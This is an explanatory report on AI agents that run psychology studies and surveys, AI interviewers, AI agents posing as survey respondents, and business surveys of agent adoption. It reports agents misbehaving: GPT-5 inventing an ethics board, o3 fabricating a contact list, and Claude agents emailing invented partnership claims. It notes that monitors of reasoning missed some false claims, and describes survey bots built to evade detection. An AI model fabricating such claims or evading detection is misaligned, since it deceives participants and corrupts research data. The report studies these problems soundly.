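In *AUTO-PSYCH*, Prystawski, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) gave a system of agents at Stanford University the well-known puzzle of why most people find HTTHHHTH more random than HTHTHTHT, even though a fair coin is equally likely to produce either sequence. The agents could publish an experiment and recruit people through Prolific without asking anyone.

The system began with four simplified theories from the psychological literature. In later rounds, one agent added a theory, first in plain English and then as a program that predicts which of two sequences a person will choose. A second agent proposed 100 to 300 pairs of sequences, and software selected about 32 that would best distinguish the theories. A third agent built the web page, launched the study and checked Prolific until 40 people had finished. The system then fitted each theory to the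 answers, looked for patterns the best one did not explain and proposed replacements.

To select the pairs, the software calculated the expected information gain of each pair c:

EIG(c) = H(M) − Σ P(r | c) H(M | r, c)

Here H(M) is the uncertainty about which theory is right before anyone answers, and the sum is the average uncertainty that remains after a response r. With two equally plausible theories, H(M) is one bit. If one theory predicts that 90% of people will choose the left sequence and the other predicts 10%, a single answer removes about 0.53 bits on average. If both predict 90%, the answer removes no uncertainty because it can't help distinguish the theories.

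The team ran this process three times from the same starting theories, with three experiments in each run. Participants took 3.5 minutes on average and earned $1 each, so paying the nine groups of 40 cost $360 before fees. Data collection took 25 to 48 minutes per experiment.

The agents had very little control over what participants saw, because they had to copy a strict template and could change only the sequences. Separate software inserted the approved consent form, and the agents' instructions prohibited them from writing or paraphrasing consent text. These measures guard against what happened in AI Village, where GPT-5 invented an ethics board. An existing Stanford ethics approval covered all nine experiments.

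A human error in merging files during set-up left two versions of the template in the agent's instructions, one of which did not randomise which sequence appeared on the left. The researchers read the agent's code and confirmed that it always used the correct version. It could have used the other one, and the resulting data would have looked normal.

Each run ended with a theory that fitted the answers better than the four starting theories, although in the third run the improvement was slight. On the combined data, the best theory explained 83% of the variation that any theory could have explained. According to the winning theories in the first two runs, people compare a sequence with a mental picture of a typical random one. According to the third run's winner, people judge whether a fair coin produced the sequence, and they distrust an overly even balance of heads and tails. The winning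 theories still made similar predictions, typically differing by no more than about nine percentage points.

Two runs of the library survey might likewise agree on how many residents would visit on Sundays but give different reasons. Either run would be enough for planning staff numbers, but a library that wanted to attract more visitors would need to know which explanation was right.

Prystawski and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and note that its small range of possible questions made experiments unusually easy to create. The discovered theories were mostly cautious revisions of the starting ones. The process produces fitted theories and short working reports, which a person would still have to turn into a paper.

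### Later studies

*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a similar system built by a team led from Princeton University. Participants chose between two products based on ratings from experts of differing reliability. Researchers set the task, its instructions, the range of possible experiments, the format for theories and two starting theories. The agents then ran ten online studies, with 250 participants in total, without a researcher stepping in. The ratings were only zeros and ones in this first run, and a second run of ten studies used number ratings instead.

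The second run produced the theory that a one-point advantage matters more between two low ratings than between two high ones. The researchers recorded its predictions publicly and tested them on new participants, a stronger check than either Explore Science or the Stanford team reported. People chose the option with the advantage between low ratings 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Another predicted effect was only about three percentage points. It passed the planned one-sided test, but its 95% confidence interval ran from slightly below zero to six points, so that part of the theory needs a larger study.

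AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog report 29 launches between them, all of which collected data. If these were the only attempts and each launch was an independent test, they would support a success rate of at least 90%, with 95% confidence. Both assumptions may be wrong, because developers normally test and repair a system before the runs they report, and each system reused its own template and code, so one hidden fault could affect every launch. The rate would also cover only launching studies and collecting data, not the quality of the questions.

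Some similarly described systems do not recruit anyone for their main results. *LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that covers everything from the design to the report, but language models play the participants. In one of three case studies, the team ran a parallel experiment with 120 people, and the results correlated strongly with the simulated ones across conditions (0.915). This helps in assessing the simulation but provides little evidence on whether agents can manage a study with live respondents.

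### The trials stage by stage

The table compares who did what in AI Village, Explore Science's trial and AUTO-PSYCH.

| Stage | AI Village | Explore Science | AUTO-PSYCH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research question | Agents | Agents, for tasks that people had chosen | People chose the puzzle, agents proposed theories |
| Design and sample size | Agents, until staff asked for a simpler plan | Agents | People fixed the format and 40 participants per experiment, agents chose the sequences |
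| Questionnaire or task | Agents | People supplied validated materials | Agents filled in a template |
| Consent and ethics | Agents made false promises, staff intervened | People | Software inserted the approved form |
| Building the study | Agents, with an upgrade paid for by staff | People built the tasks, agents drafted the recruitment page | Agents |
| Launch and recruiting | Agents, mostly blocked | A person published the agents' draft | Agents |
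| Monitoring | Agents and staff | Two experimenters | Agents checked when collection had finished |
| Data analysis | Agents, but the planned analysis was impossible | Agents | Agents |
| Report | Agents | Agents, with figures selected by people | Working reports only |

AI Village gave its agents the most autonomy, and its study was the least usable. AUTO-PSYCH's agents had more control over recruiting than those in any other trial, but the least control over what participants read. Letting agents launch a study unattended is much less risky when people have already approved almost everything it will send out.

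Explore Science's trial comes closest to the middle form of the forecast, since agents did most of the work and a person approved the launch. But people supplied the whole questionnaire, which an agent would draft under the middle form. AUTO-PSYCH recruited participants unattended, which is one demanding part of the strong form, but only for a single type of experiment. None of the three trials combined a questionnaire written by agents, successful recruiting and a sound report in one study. The trials also provide almost no evidence on how well an agent handles a participant who complains, asks to withdraw or reports a broken page.

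### Access, materials and money

The most obvious difference is in access to participants. Prolific gives software an authorised way to reach people who have already agreed to receive invitations. AutoRA, an earlier framework for automated experiments, could recruit through Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, a similar marketplace. In AI Village, the agents had to use web pages designed for people, on sites that try to exclude bots. A more capable model might get past more of those barriers, but it would be evading the site owner's rule. A research company would find it easier and more defensible to buy access to a panel.

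Ready-made materials removed another source of failure, because the agents at Explore Science and Stanford could not leave out an experimental task that people had already built into the page. Software at Stanford also checked that each theory ran as a program before using it. AI Village had no equivalent check. A simple one would have been enough, such as submitting a few test answers and blocking the launch if the condition was missing from the data.

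Pay also affects recruitment. Participants on Prolific received a dollar for a few minutes' work or about $16 for a longer session, while AI Village asked strangers to take part for free. Students with no budget, no mailing list and only two weeks might also have struggled to find 126 people. The 39 recruits are therefore a poor measure of how agents would perform with an ordinary research budget.

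Differences between models cannot fully explain the contrast, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was used in both settings. It was useful as one of several models in Explore Science's system. As one of the six agents in AI Village, it tested the form but then contributed nothing to recruiting, because LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter had banned it. The comparison is not exact, since Explore Science assigned each model to the parts of the job it did best.

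The scaffold accounts for some of this. AI Village uses a very general one that lets agents click, type and run commands, and Tekofsky cautions that it may hide abilities that a specialised tool would reveal. For example, an agent that can send email through a direct connection may fail when it has to find the right button in Gmail. Working in a group could also hurt the agents' performance. In an earlier project, o3 made up a contact list of 93 people, the other agents treated it as real, and the group lost more than eight hours.

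Agents also had problems with memory. During the survey project, o3 recorded 26 supposed software bugs, including broken links to shared documents. Tekofsky suspects that the agents were damaging the links when they condensed their memories to save space. Kirgis and colleagues saw a related problem in their machine-learning experiments, where agents lost track of explicit instructions after the scaffold compressed the record of their work. Explore Science's system keeps its results in files and looks up papers as needed. When the researchers removed the component that retrieves papers, the average number of invented references rose from zero to six.

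No team has changed these conditions one at a time. Researchers could run a direct test cheaply, by research standards, by giving general-purpose agents like AI Village's a Prolific account and a few hundred dollars and checking whether they still forget the experiment.

### Newer models in the open setting

AI Village has not repeated the survey with newer models, but it has repeated a fundraising project. Fundraising also requires agents to find strangers online and persuade them to do something, so the repeat offers a rough check on whether newer models would be better at recruiting participants.

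Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap* reports that in spring 2025 four agents worked for about two hours a day over 30 days and raised $1,481 for one charity and $503 for another. In April 2026 staff set the same goal for newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that the newer models raised $510, about a quarter of the earlier total.

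The newer agents produced more and better material, including several websites, a promotional video and a quiz, but they mostly promoted the campaign to the wrong audience, other AI agents. On one small blogging site for agents, Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments. The 2025 agents similarly tended to write coordination documents instead of raising money, according to AI Digest.

It would be wrong to conclude that the newer models were worse at fundraising, because the conditions had changed in ways that could explain the whole difference:

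- In 2025 members of the public could join the group chat, help the agents and then donate. By 2026 only agents could write there, and fewer people were following.
- An agent asking for donations was a novelty in 2025 and less of one a year later.
- The newer agents could not contact strangers freely. gemini-3-1-pro (2026), in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village*, a post by one of the agents, mentions a strict rule against unsolicited outreach. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026) adds that staff introduced a tool for requesting approval, and that a bug swallowed all the requests on its first day.
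- For weeks the agents believed that the 2025 total was only $232, and celebrated beating it.

The result does count against the idea that better models alone would have fixed the recruiting problem. The campaign ended with 17 donors, and its donation page (AI Village, 2026) shows a goal of $5,000. Donations and survey responses depend on other people's decisions, unlike websites and videos, which an agent can finish alone.

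A preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro ran both AUTO-PSYCH and AutoCog, which together collected data from hundreds of participants. Gemini 3.1 Pro also took part in the fundraiser, where it noticed that the agents were having repetitive conversations with one another and made a sensible note to avoid certain threads. When it later condensed its memory, it rewrote the note as a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

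AI Village provides better evidence of progress within 2025, when it gave 16 goals to 19 models. Tekofsky found that models from early in the year often made up resources or abandoned their goals, while those from late in the year usually stayed on task. In one project, Claude Opus 4.5 made 18 exhibits for an online museum and Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 8. This suggests that a newer agent would be more likely to notice a missing experimental condition. But AI Village ran only one copy of each model, and each copy accumulated its own memories, so some of the differences may come from the copies rather than the models.

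Greater persistence also increases the harm when an agent misinforms people. In two projects in late 2025, Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or about the popularity of a game. Only a few dozen reached a real address, but all of them would have arrived if the agents had had a working mailing list. Staff then reviewed 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning and found 64 cases in which an agent stated that it would fabricate something and did so. Agents also made false claims without any sign of intent, and a supervisor who only looked for suspicious reasoning would have missed those claims.

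### Missing failures

Nearly all the successful trials come from teams testing systems they had built themselves. A team whose agents paid the wrong people or sent out a broken questionnaire has little reason to publish the result, and AI Village's failure is well documented largely because the project runs in public. The failure rate of agents that run studies with participants is therefore unknown, and probably higher than the published trials suggest.

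*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* shows how a developer can reduce this problem. Ko Fujimura, who built the system, froze it after a pilot run, registered four more runs in advance and reported all five. Outside AI reviewers who read only the papers judged all five to be at or near the standard of a conference workshop. None of the studies recruited participants. For studies that do, the same approach would mean registering each launch in advance and reporting every one, including those that a person had to stop.

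## AI as interviewer and as respondent

The agents in these trials sent participants a fixed form or task. A language model can also act as an interviewer, asking people questions by text or voice and following up on their answers, which may let researchers learn more from each participant. An AI respondent is a model that answers a survey in place of a person. AI respondents are often undeclared, and can then distort the results of any online survey.

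### Telephone surveys with fixed questions

The simplest job for an AI interviewer is to read out set questions and record the answers. Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney (2025), in *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents*, tested this with 33 multiple-choice and numerical questions, mostly about health. A phone agent made by BlandAI called each participant and transcribed the conversation. OpenAI's GPT-4o then worked out the answers from the transcript.

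The transcripts had an average word error rate of 7.7%. This rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words divided by the number of words spoken. GPT-4o still identified 98% of the answers correctly, probably because a reply such as "I'd go for the second one" stays clear when a word or two is wrong.

At 98% accuracy, about half of completed 33-question surveys would contain at least one wrong answer if errors are independent (1 − 0.98^33 = 49%). Random errors of this size barely affect most survey results. If 30% of people would answer yes to a question, flipping 2% of the answers at random gives 30.8%. The errors matter more when someone acts on one person's answers, for example to decide who can join a clinical trial.

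Only eight people, mostly from the researchers' own group, completed 40 surveys between them, each time answering as an invented character whose details they had just read. So they didn't have to remember their own income or admit to anything embarrassing. The study also didn't compare the system with a human interviewer. The 98% figure measures how well the system captures clear answers from cooperative people.

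*AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) tested an AI interviewer under conditions closer to normal, using an existing 30-minute panel survey of 123 questions. Completion and satisfaction improved after technical changes between two waves of calls, and people who received a shorter version were more likely to feel comfortable with an AI interviewer. The system still had trouble with exact transcription and with respondents who misbehaved.

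### Follow-up questions

A fixed form can include a question about why people gave an answer, but it can't adapt to the reply. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys* (2025), Austin, Hohe and colleagues tested how much an AI interviewer adds. They randomly assigned 2,243 people, recruited through the panel company CloudResearch, to five versions of a survey about immigration and tariffs. One version had only multiple-choice questions, and another added "Why do you hold this position on this issue?" The other three used an AI interviewer before, after or instead of the multiple-choice questions.

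Answers to the AI interviewer averaged 70 words longer on immigration and 57 words longer on tariffs than answers to the fixed "why" question, making them more than twice as long. They also contained more distinct reasons, by an average of 0.75 on immigration and 0.63 on tariffs.

The median time rose from under 7 minutes with multiple-choice questions alone to 14.5 minutes when the AI interview came first. Satisfaction was 0.06 points lower on a seven-point scale with an AI interviewer, a difference that could be due to chance. Ten people dropped out, all before the interview section. The participants were paid panel members, who may tolerate a long survey better than the general public. One of the researchers works at CloudResearch, which made the interviewing tool.

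Explaining an opinion can change it. Austin and colleagues repeated the multiple-choice questions later in the survey. People who talked to the AI after first answering were more likely to change their answers than people who had no follow-up, by 13 percentage points on immigration and 8 points on tariffs. Their answers also became slightly more extreme. The fixed "why" question had similar but less certain effects on extremity, so the cause may be giving reasons at all rather than giving them to an AI. A library that wants both a number and an explanation could ask residents whether they would visit on Sundays before interviewing them, and report that first answer.

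The experiment also tested a language model as an analyst. When it labelled individual comments with the reasons they contained, only 4 of the 300 labels the researchers checked were clearly wrong. It was much worse at judging from a summary how common each reason was. In one example, it rated concern for families as highly prevalent and a clean criminal record as moderately prevalent, but the actual shares were 13.5% and 48.6%. An agent that writes a report should therefore label every answer and count the labels, and a supervisor can check a sample of the labels.

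### Comparisons with human interviewers

In *Can AI interview?*, Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human interviewer or a small AI model running on the researchers' own computers. Both followed the same guide to ask about times the students had needed academic help. The researchers wrote the main questions, and the AI could add only follow-up questions to them.

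| Average per interview, unless stated | AI interviewer (20 interviews) | Human interviewer (21 interviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 31 | 14 |
| Total text from the student | 3,244 characters | 1,968 characters |
| Length of one answer | 112 characters | 150 characters |
| Median duration | 28.9 minutes | 28.3 minutes |
| Time to write a question | 3 seconds | 39 seconds |
| How specific the answers were, from 1 to 5 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
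| Students who skipped a question | 5 | 0 |

The AI collected 65% more text in about the same time because it wrote its questions much faster. Answers were almost always on topic with both kinds of interviewer. The differences in specificity and in the length of individual answers could be due to chance, but the study was too small to show that the two were equally good. The results are compatible with human interviewers getting answers that were up to about 0.7 points more specific, which would be a substantial difference on a five-point scale.

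The table also excludes the four AI interviews from the first day, one in six of all those the AI conducted. That day the AI repeated questions and, in one interview, produced long passages unrelated to the subject. The researchers discarded the four interviews and revised the system. An agent running the study unattended would have had to detect the fault itself to avoid wasting more people's time.

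In *Conversations at Scale*, Geiecke and Jaravel (2025) compared GPT-4o with more highly trained interviewers (PhD students or recent PhD graduates). Eight sociology PhD students, who did not know which kind of interviewer had produced each transcript, graded the transcripts from 1 to 5 against what they thought an expert could have achieved with the same respondent.

| Interview | Grade against an expert using text chat | Grade against an expert face to face |
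|---|---|---|
| Human, face to face | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Human, text chat | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| AI, text chat | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| AI, voice | 3.9 | 3.4 |

Each average comes from only 15 to 17 grades and has a standard error of about 0.3, so the gap between the AI's voice interviews and the human face-to-face ones could easily be due to chance. The clearest difference is between human interviewers who talked and those who typed. The student experiment used typing throughout, which probably helped the AI. An earlier small comparison, *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024), also found similar answer quality with AI and human interviewers, but its estimates were imprecise.

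Geiecke and Jaravel also interviewed 466 Americans about what gives their lives meaning. People wrote 142% more words in the AI interview than others did in open text boxes. But it is uncertain how much of such gains comes from the AI's ability to adapt. Geiecke and Jaravel cite an experiment by Cuevas and colleagues (2025) in which respondents were more satisfied with an AI interviewer than with a set list of follow-up questions, but didn't give richer answers. A longer fixed questionnaire might therefore capture some of the benefit, with less risk of asking an unsuitable question.

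### The cost in respondents' time

Austin and colleagues estimate that the computing for an AI interview cost less than one cent. The respondents' time cost far more. Everyone in the experiment received $3, which worked out at about $26 an hour for the multiple-choice survey and $12 an hour for the longest AI version. Matching the higher rate would have meant paying each respondent about $6.30 for that AI version.

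With $3,000 for participants, a library could then afford either 1,000 short surveys or about 480 interviews. The margin of error on a 50% result would be 3.1 percentage points for the surveys and 4.5 for the interviews. The short survey is better for estimating how many residents would come on Sundays, and the interviews for finding out what would keep people away.

People differ in how they feel about being interviewed by an AI. In *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), 47% of 66 people interviewed by an AI reported feeling less pressure than with a human researcher. But 38% leaned towards a human interviewer and 20% towards an AI, with the rest in the middle. The five people who skipped questions in the student experiment may have felt freer to refuse a machine, or they may have tired of its constant follow-ups.

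AI interviewing is already possible on a large scale. In December 2025 Anthropic introduced Anthropic Interviewer, a tool that uses Claude to plan interviews, conduct them and help analyse the transcripts, and reported using it to interview 1,250 professionals about AI in their work. Researchers reviewed the plan and took part in the analysis, so the project was closer to the middle form of the forecast than to the strong one. Anthropic is the only source for these results and did not compare the tool with human interviewers. The project provides much weaker evidence about the quality of the answers than about the number of people AI can interview.

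### Agents that answer surveys

Researchers often pay people to answer surveys, so people have a reason to let a machine answer for them. In 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, published a study in the journal PNAS of an AI agent he had built to answer online surveys as if it were a person. The agent evaded 99.8% of 6,000 attempts to detect it, according to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*. Each response cost about five cents, while people are typically paid $1.50 for a survey, as 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys* reports. Westwood also calculated that 10 to 52 false responses would have reversed the predicted winner in seven major national polls before the 2024 US election. So few would have been enough partly because the race was close.

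*The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tested one agent design with several openly available models on an experimental survey site. The agent could pass standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless respondents. The researchers also tested a defence. Both studies provide evidence of what agents can do, but neither measured how many respondents in ordinary surveys are agents.

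Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, came closer to measuring that. They chose five tests that people rarely fail but many agents fail, and gave the tests to people in person and to respondents from seven online sources. The last column of the table corrects for the 2.4% of people who failed in person. If every agent fails and a share f of humans fails, the share of agents is (observed failure rate − f) / (1 − f).

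| Source of respondents | Failed at least one test | Implied share of agents |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 2.4% | None |
| Prolific | 6.0% | 4% |
| Verasight | 8.6% | 6% |
| CloudResearch Connect | 10.8% | 9% |
| Cint Theorem | 11.8% | 10% |
| Clickworker | 14.3% | 12% |
| Qualtrics panel | 19.6% | 18% |
| Amazon Mechanical Turk | 41.0% | 40% |

The implied shares may be too high, because people at home can fail by pasting text or looking up answers, which they could hardly do in front of a research assistant. The samples were also small, and Prolific's rate was not significantly higher than the in-person rate. On the other hand, the tests missed up to a third of responses when a person helped the agent. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests evaded detection every time, but each response cost $6.23 to produce and the survey paid $1. Someone who wanted to influence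 the result might still accept that loss.

A preprint funded by Prolific gives much lower figures. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the preprint flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The participants all had high approval ratings from earlier studies, which could explain part of the difference. Westwood objects that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and has not let outsiders examine its detection tool. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood and others have overstated the danger and confused separate risks. PNAS rejected their letter, and two of them have ties to Prolific.

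Both sets of measurements put Mechanical Turk far above the other platforms, and it has since announced that it is closing to new customers. For the better panels, the evidence suggests that the problem was real but limited in late 2026, though it could grow as agents become cheaper and easier to use.

Rothschild and colleagues are right that the risks differ. In the Prolific study, the responses flagged on Mechanical Turk were poor, while real chatbots did better than people on nearly all measures, so older and simpler bots probably produced many of the flagged responses. Some suspected bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes evidence from the researcher Leib Litman of people abroad who fill in surveys for money in a language they barely understand. Genuine participants can use chatbots too.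 *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports a pilot on Prolific in which 45% of participants copied or pasted text, or tried to, on a page with an open question. That doesn't prove that they used AI, but it is a reason to be careful about treating typed answers as a person's own words.

This also complicates the case for AI interviewers, because a chatbot can produce long, relevant answers. If researchers judged interviews by word count, one full of pasted text would look like a success. Guven and colleagues avoided this problem by having students sit in a room next to the interviewers, which most online studies can't do.

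### How a few agents change a result

Suppose a survey gets 1,000 responses, but 50 come from AI agents that all answer yes to a question on which humans are evenly split. The 950 humans give 475 yes answers and the agents add 50, so the result is 52.5% yes instead of 50%. In general, if a is the share of respondents that are agents, r is the share of agents that answer yes, and p is the share of humans who do, the result is off by a(r − p).

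An error of 2.5 percentage points is smaller than the survey's margin of error of 3.1 points, but a larger sample reduces only the margin of error. With 10,000 respondents and the same share of agents, the margin falls to 1 point and the result is still 2.5 points too high, so the true answer lies outside the margin of error.

Results for small groups are easier to distort. If the 1,000 respondents include 50 real wheelchair users, and all 50 agents also claim to use a wheelchair and give the same answer, the result for that group would be 75% instead of 50%. If the agents' answers matched the human split, the result would not change, but the count of human respondents would still be too high.

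Imperfect screening can help a great deal. If a check removes 90% of the agents and wrongly removes 2.4% of the humans, the result falls from 52.5% to about 50.3%. But the check also excludes 23 real people from the results, and they may lose their payment. If those people differ from the rest, for instance because they are not native speakers, the screening introduces its own bias. An agent that rejects responses without review would therefore be deciding whether people get paid based on uncertain evidence.

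### The price of better samples

Westwood's proposed remedies include stricter identity checks and recruiting from address or voter lists. An identity check makes it harder to run many false accounts, but a verified person can still paste in a chatbot's answers. The check also creates a record linking participants to their identities, which may discourage honest answers about illness or crime.

When researchers recruit by address, they choose the households, so an agent cannot volunteer. *Public opinion trends in American society* describes the threat from AI respondents as substantially smaller for these samples, and almost absent when interviews take place face to face. However, many of the people invited never respond, and those who answer online can still use a chatbot. Letters and visits also take much longer than recruiting through an online panel, though agents could still prepare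 the letters and analyse the replies.

Whether a verified sample is worth its price depends on how the agents answer. Suppose verification doubles the cost per person, so the same budget pays for 500 verified people or for 1,000 respondents of whom 5% are agents. In the example where every agent answers yes, the typical error (the root mean square error, which combines bias and sampling error) is 3.0 points for the larger sample and 2.2 for the verified one. If only 60% of the agents answer yes, the larger sample's error falls to 1.7 points, making it the better choice. Researchers usually don't know how the agents answer, which is a reason to pay for a small verified sample as a check on the large one.

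### Evidence that cheaper surveys are valid

AI makes it cheaper both to ask questions and to fake the answers, so more surveys may not produce more valid knowledge. Stronger evidence of validity would link the answers to something outside the survey, since word counts, satisfaction scores and fast completion can't establish it. Geiecke and Jaravel describe one such result from Chopra and Haaland, who used AI to interview people about why they don't invest in the stock market. The interviews helped predict the choices those people made in a follow-up survey eight months later.

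Another test is to compare samples. Zhang and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. The average rating was 2.33 on Mechanical Turk and 0.86 among people tested in person. After the researchers removed the suspected agents, the Mechanical Turk average fell to 1.22 and no longer differed significantly from the in-person average. Anyone relying on the raw data would have greatly overestimated how ethical the public considers the practice.

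The library could run its own test by surveying one group of residents through a cheap online panel and another by post, then opening on a few trial Sundays and counting visitors. If the panel predicted attendance as well as the postal survey did, and continued to do so for other questions, the library could save money by using online panels. If the online prediction changed whenever the library switched panels or screened out suspected agents, it would be too unreliable to use, despite the lower cost.

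## How widely agents are used, by company surveys and by usage records

Company surveys from 2026 give figures from 10% to 89% for different levels of agent use. PYMNTS's *51% of Executives Say Internal Barriers Hold AI Back More Than Technology*, a November summary of research on large US companies, reports that 89% of them use agentic AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. In Deloitte's *AI Agents are Only the Beginning*, 15% of organisations have scaled, coordinated systems of several agents. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), an IT services company, found that 10% of companies let agents make decisions in several business functions without a person's sign-off, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav. The US Census Bureau's July figure for firms using AI of any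 kind was only 22%.

These results conflict much less than they seem to, because they describe different organisations and different kinds of use.

| Figure | Who answered | What it counts | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89%, PYMNTS | Large US companies (the summary gives no sample size) | Any use of agentic AI | Publisher promoting its own index of companies' AI use |
| 40%, McKinsey | 595 people at organisations with revenue of $1 billion or more | Agents past the pilot stage | Advises companies on AI |
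| 15%, Deloitte | 501 US leaders involved in their organisation's work on agents | Scaled, coordinated use of several agents | Sells help with adopting agents |
| 10%, TCS | More than 1,300 leaders in 25 countries | Permission to decide in several functions without sign-off | Sells IT and AI services |
| 22%, Census Bureau | US firms of all sizes | Any use of AI | Government agency with no product to sell |

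Most US firms are small, so the Census Bureau's figure mainly reflects small employers, while the other surveys lean towards large ones. McKinsey's data show a similar divide. Among its 1,035 respondents at organisations with revenue below $1 billion, 22% reported scaling agents. The match with the Census figure is a coincidence, because McKinsey's smaller organisations include some with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, and it asked only about agents. A town library has more in common with the small employers in the Census data.

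The definition of use matters just as much. In the PYMNTS research, 78% of companies would limit agents to reading company directories, and only 20% would let them complete tasks with approval or act alone. An agent that can only read directories can't launch a survey, so the 20% is more relevant to the middle and strong forms of the forecast. That figure combines companies that would require approval with those that would let agents act alone.

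Deloitte's 15%, unlike the other figures, is a share of organisations that were already at least piloting agents. Another 43% of them were expanding agents across functions, so 58% had gone beyond small tests. Assuming that this is roughly what McKinsey means by scaling and that the two surveys covered similar organisations, Deloitte's result would match McKinsey's 40% if about 69% of large organisations had at least a pilot (0.58 × 0.69 = 0.40). About 10% of large organisations would then have coordinated systems (0.15 × 0.69 = 0.10). That is close to the 9% of TCS respondents who said their companies use agents that can safely coordinate work across different business applications. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the countries and questions differ.

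A company can also count as a user when only one department uses agents. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives McKinsey's results by business function, from 1,719 responses collected in May and June 2026. IT was highest, with 12% of respondents scaling agents there, followed by knowledge management at 11% and software engineering at 10%, while manufacturing was lowest at 3%. A survey team outside IT and knowledge management would therefore be in a function where at most about 10% of respondents are scaling agents. According to ITPro, 47% of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents.

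### What holds companies back, and what they expect

Deloitte asked leaders what prevents organisations from scaling agents. The most common answer, given by 72%, was data that is scattered or hard to reach. Trusting and governing agents was a problem for 70%, and 67% named the cost and complexity of connecting agents to existing systems. Survey teams face similar problems. A research team may keep its old questionnaires in one system, client agreements in another and respondents' details in a third, and it may have good reasons not to give an agent access to all of them.

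Leaders consider their organisations least prepared where agents would change daily work. In Deloitte's results, 52% considered their organisation prepared in vision and strategy, 39% in risk, security and governance, 25% in workforce and 21% in business processes. Even among organisations with scaled, coordinated agents, only 46% thought their processes were ready.

Most of the leaders Deloitte interviewed said their organisations were adding agents to existing processes instead of redesigning the processes. An AI architect at a healthcare company said redesign was too expensive because the company had to show a return within three to six months. Adding agents this way resembles what factory owners did when they replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. This may be a sensible start for surveys, because an agent that drafts questionnaires within the existing process leaves the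 existing checks in place.

The same leaders expect much more by the end of the decade.

| Expectation | Within two years (2028) | Within four years (2030) |
|---|---|---|
| About half or more of business processes redesigned around agents | 31% | 74% |
| Agents coordinate with each other across functions | 25% | 58% |
| Agents power most processes | | 61% |
| Most agents are largely autonomous, with people mainly overseeing them | | 61% |

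Deloitte's wording for the first expectation varies between "nearly half", "at least half" and "the majority" of processes, so the 74% is less precise than it looks. The two figures of 61% come from separate questions. News Anyway combines them into a claim that Deloitte's respondents did not make, that 61% of leaders expect agents to power most of their processes by 2030 with little or no human involvement. An organisation could use agents in most of its processes and still have people approve the important steps. Of these leaders, 75% thought that people working with agents create more value than automation alone.

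Another 74%, from an earlier Deloitte survey, is the share of leaders who expected their organisation to use agents at least moderately within two years, by 2027. News Anyway adds that 23% expected extensive use and 5% expected full integration into their operations. Only 21% said their organisation had a mature system for governing agents. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 leaders for *The State of AI in the Enterprise* in August and September 2025, and deliberately chose organisations on the leading edge of AI.

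Neither sample represents ordinary employers. Everyone in the newer one works on their organisation's plans for agents, and 55% hold technology roles, so they have professional reasons to expect success. Their answers are better evidence of where companies intend to spend money than of what agents will be able to do. They also expect most of the redesign in the second half of the period, with a jump from 31% in 2028 to 74% in 2030, and those later targets will take the longest to check. The forecast's deadline, the end of 2029, falls between those dates.

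### What people use agents for

Executives may not know how their employees use agents, but the companies that provide the agents keep records. Anthropic classified 998,481 tool calls made through its public programming interface, which other companies use to build products. Nearly half were for software engineering. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up no more than a few percent.

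OpenAI's records show a similar concentration. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other office work. Most of the researchers were OpenAI staff, and two outside academics worked on the study as paid contractors. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, but the share of customers using it still varied widely by account type. The table compares Codex with ChatGPT in June 2026. Tokens are the small units of text that a model reads and writes.

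| Accounts | Active users who used Codex within 28 days | Share of output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

A minority of users can therefore account for most of the output, as in the earlier example of ten employees who run most of a company's surveys. Token shares exaggerate this concentration because an agent writes a lot of text while it works through files and error messages. An agent may use many thousands of tokens to build a questionnaire that a chatbot could write in a few hundred.

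Codex is also an imperfect measure of agent use. ChatGPT has some agent features, and 21.9% of its turns (each a request and the work that follows) used at least one outside tool. The share for Codex was 60.3%, so some people use the agent mainly for conversation. "Under 1%" underestimates how many individuals use any agent.

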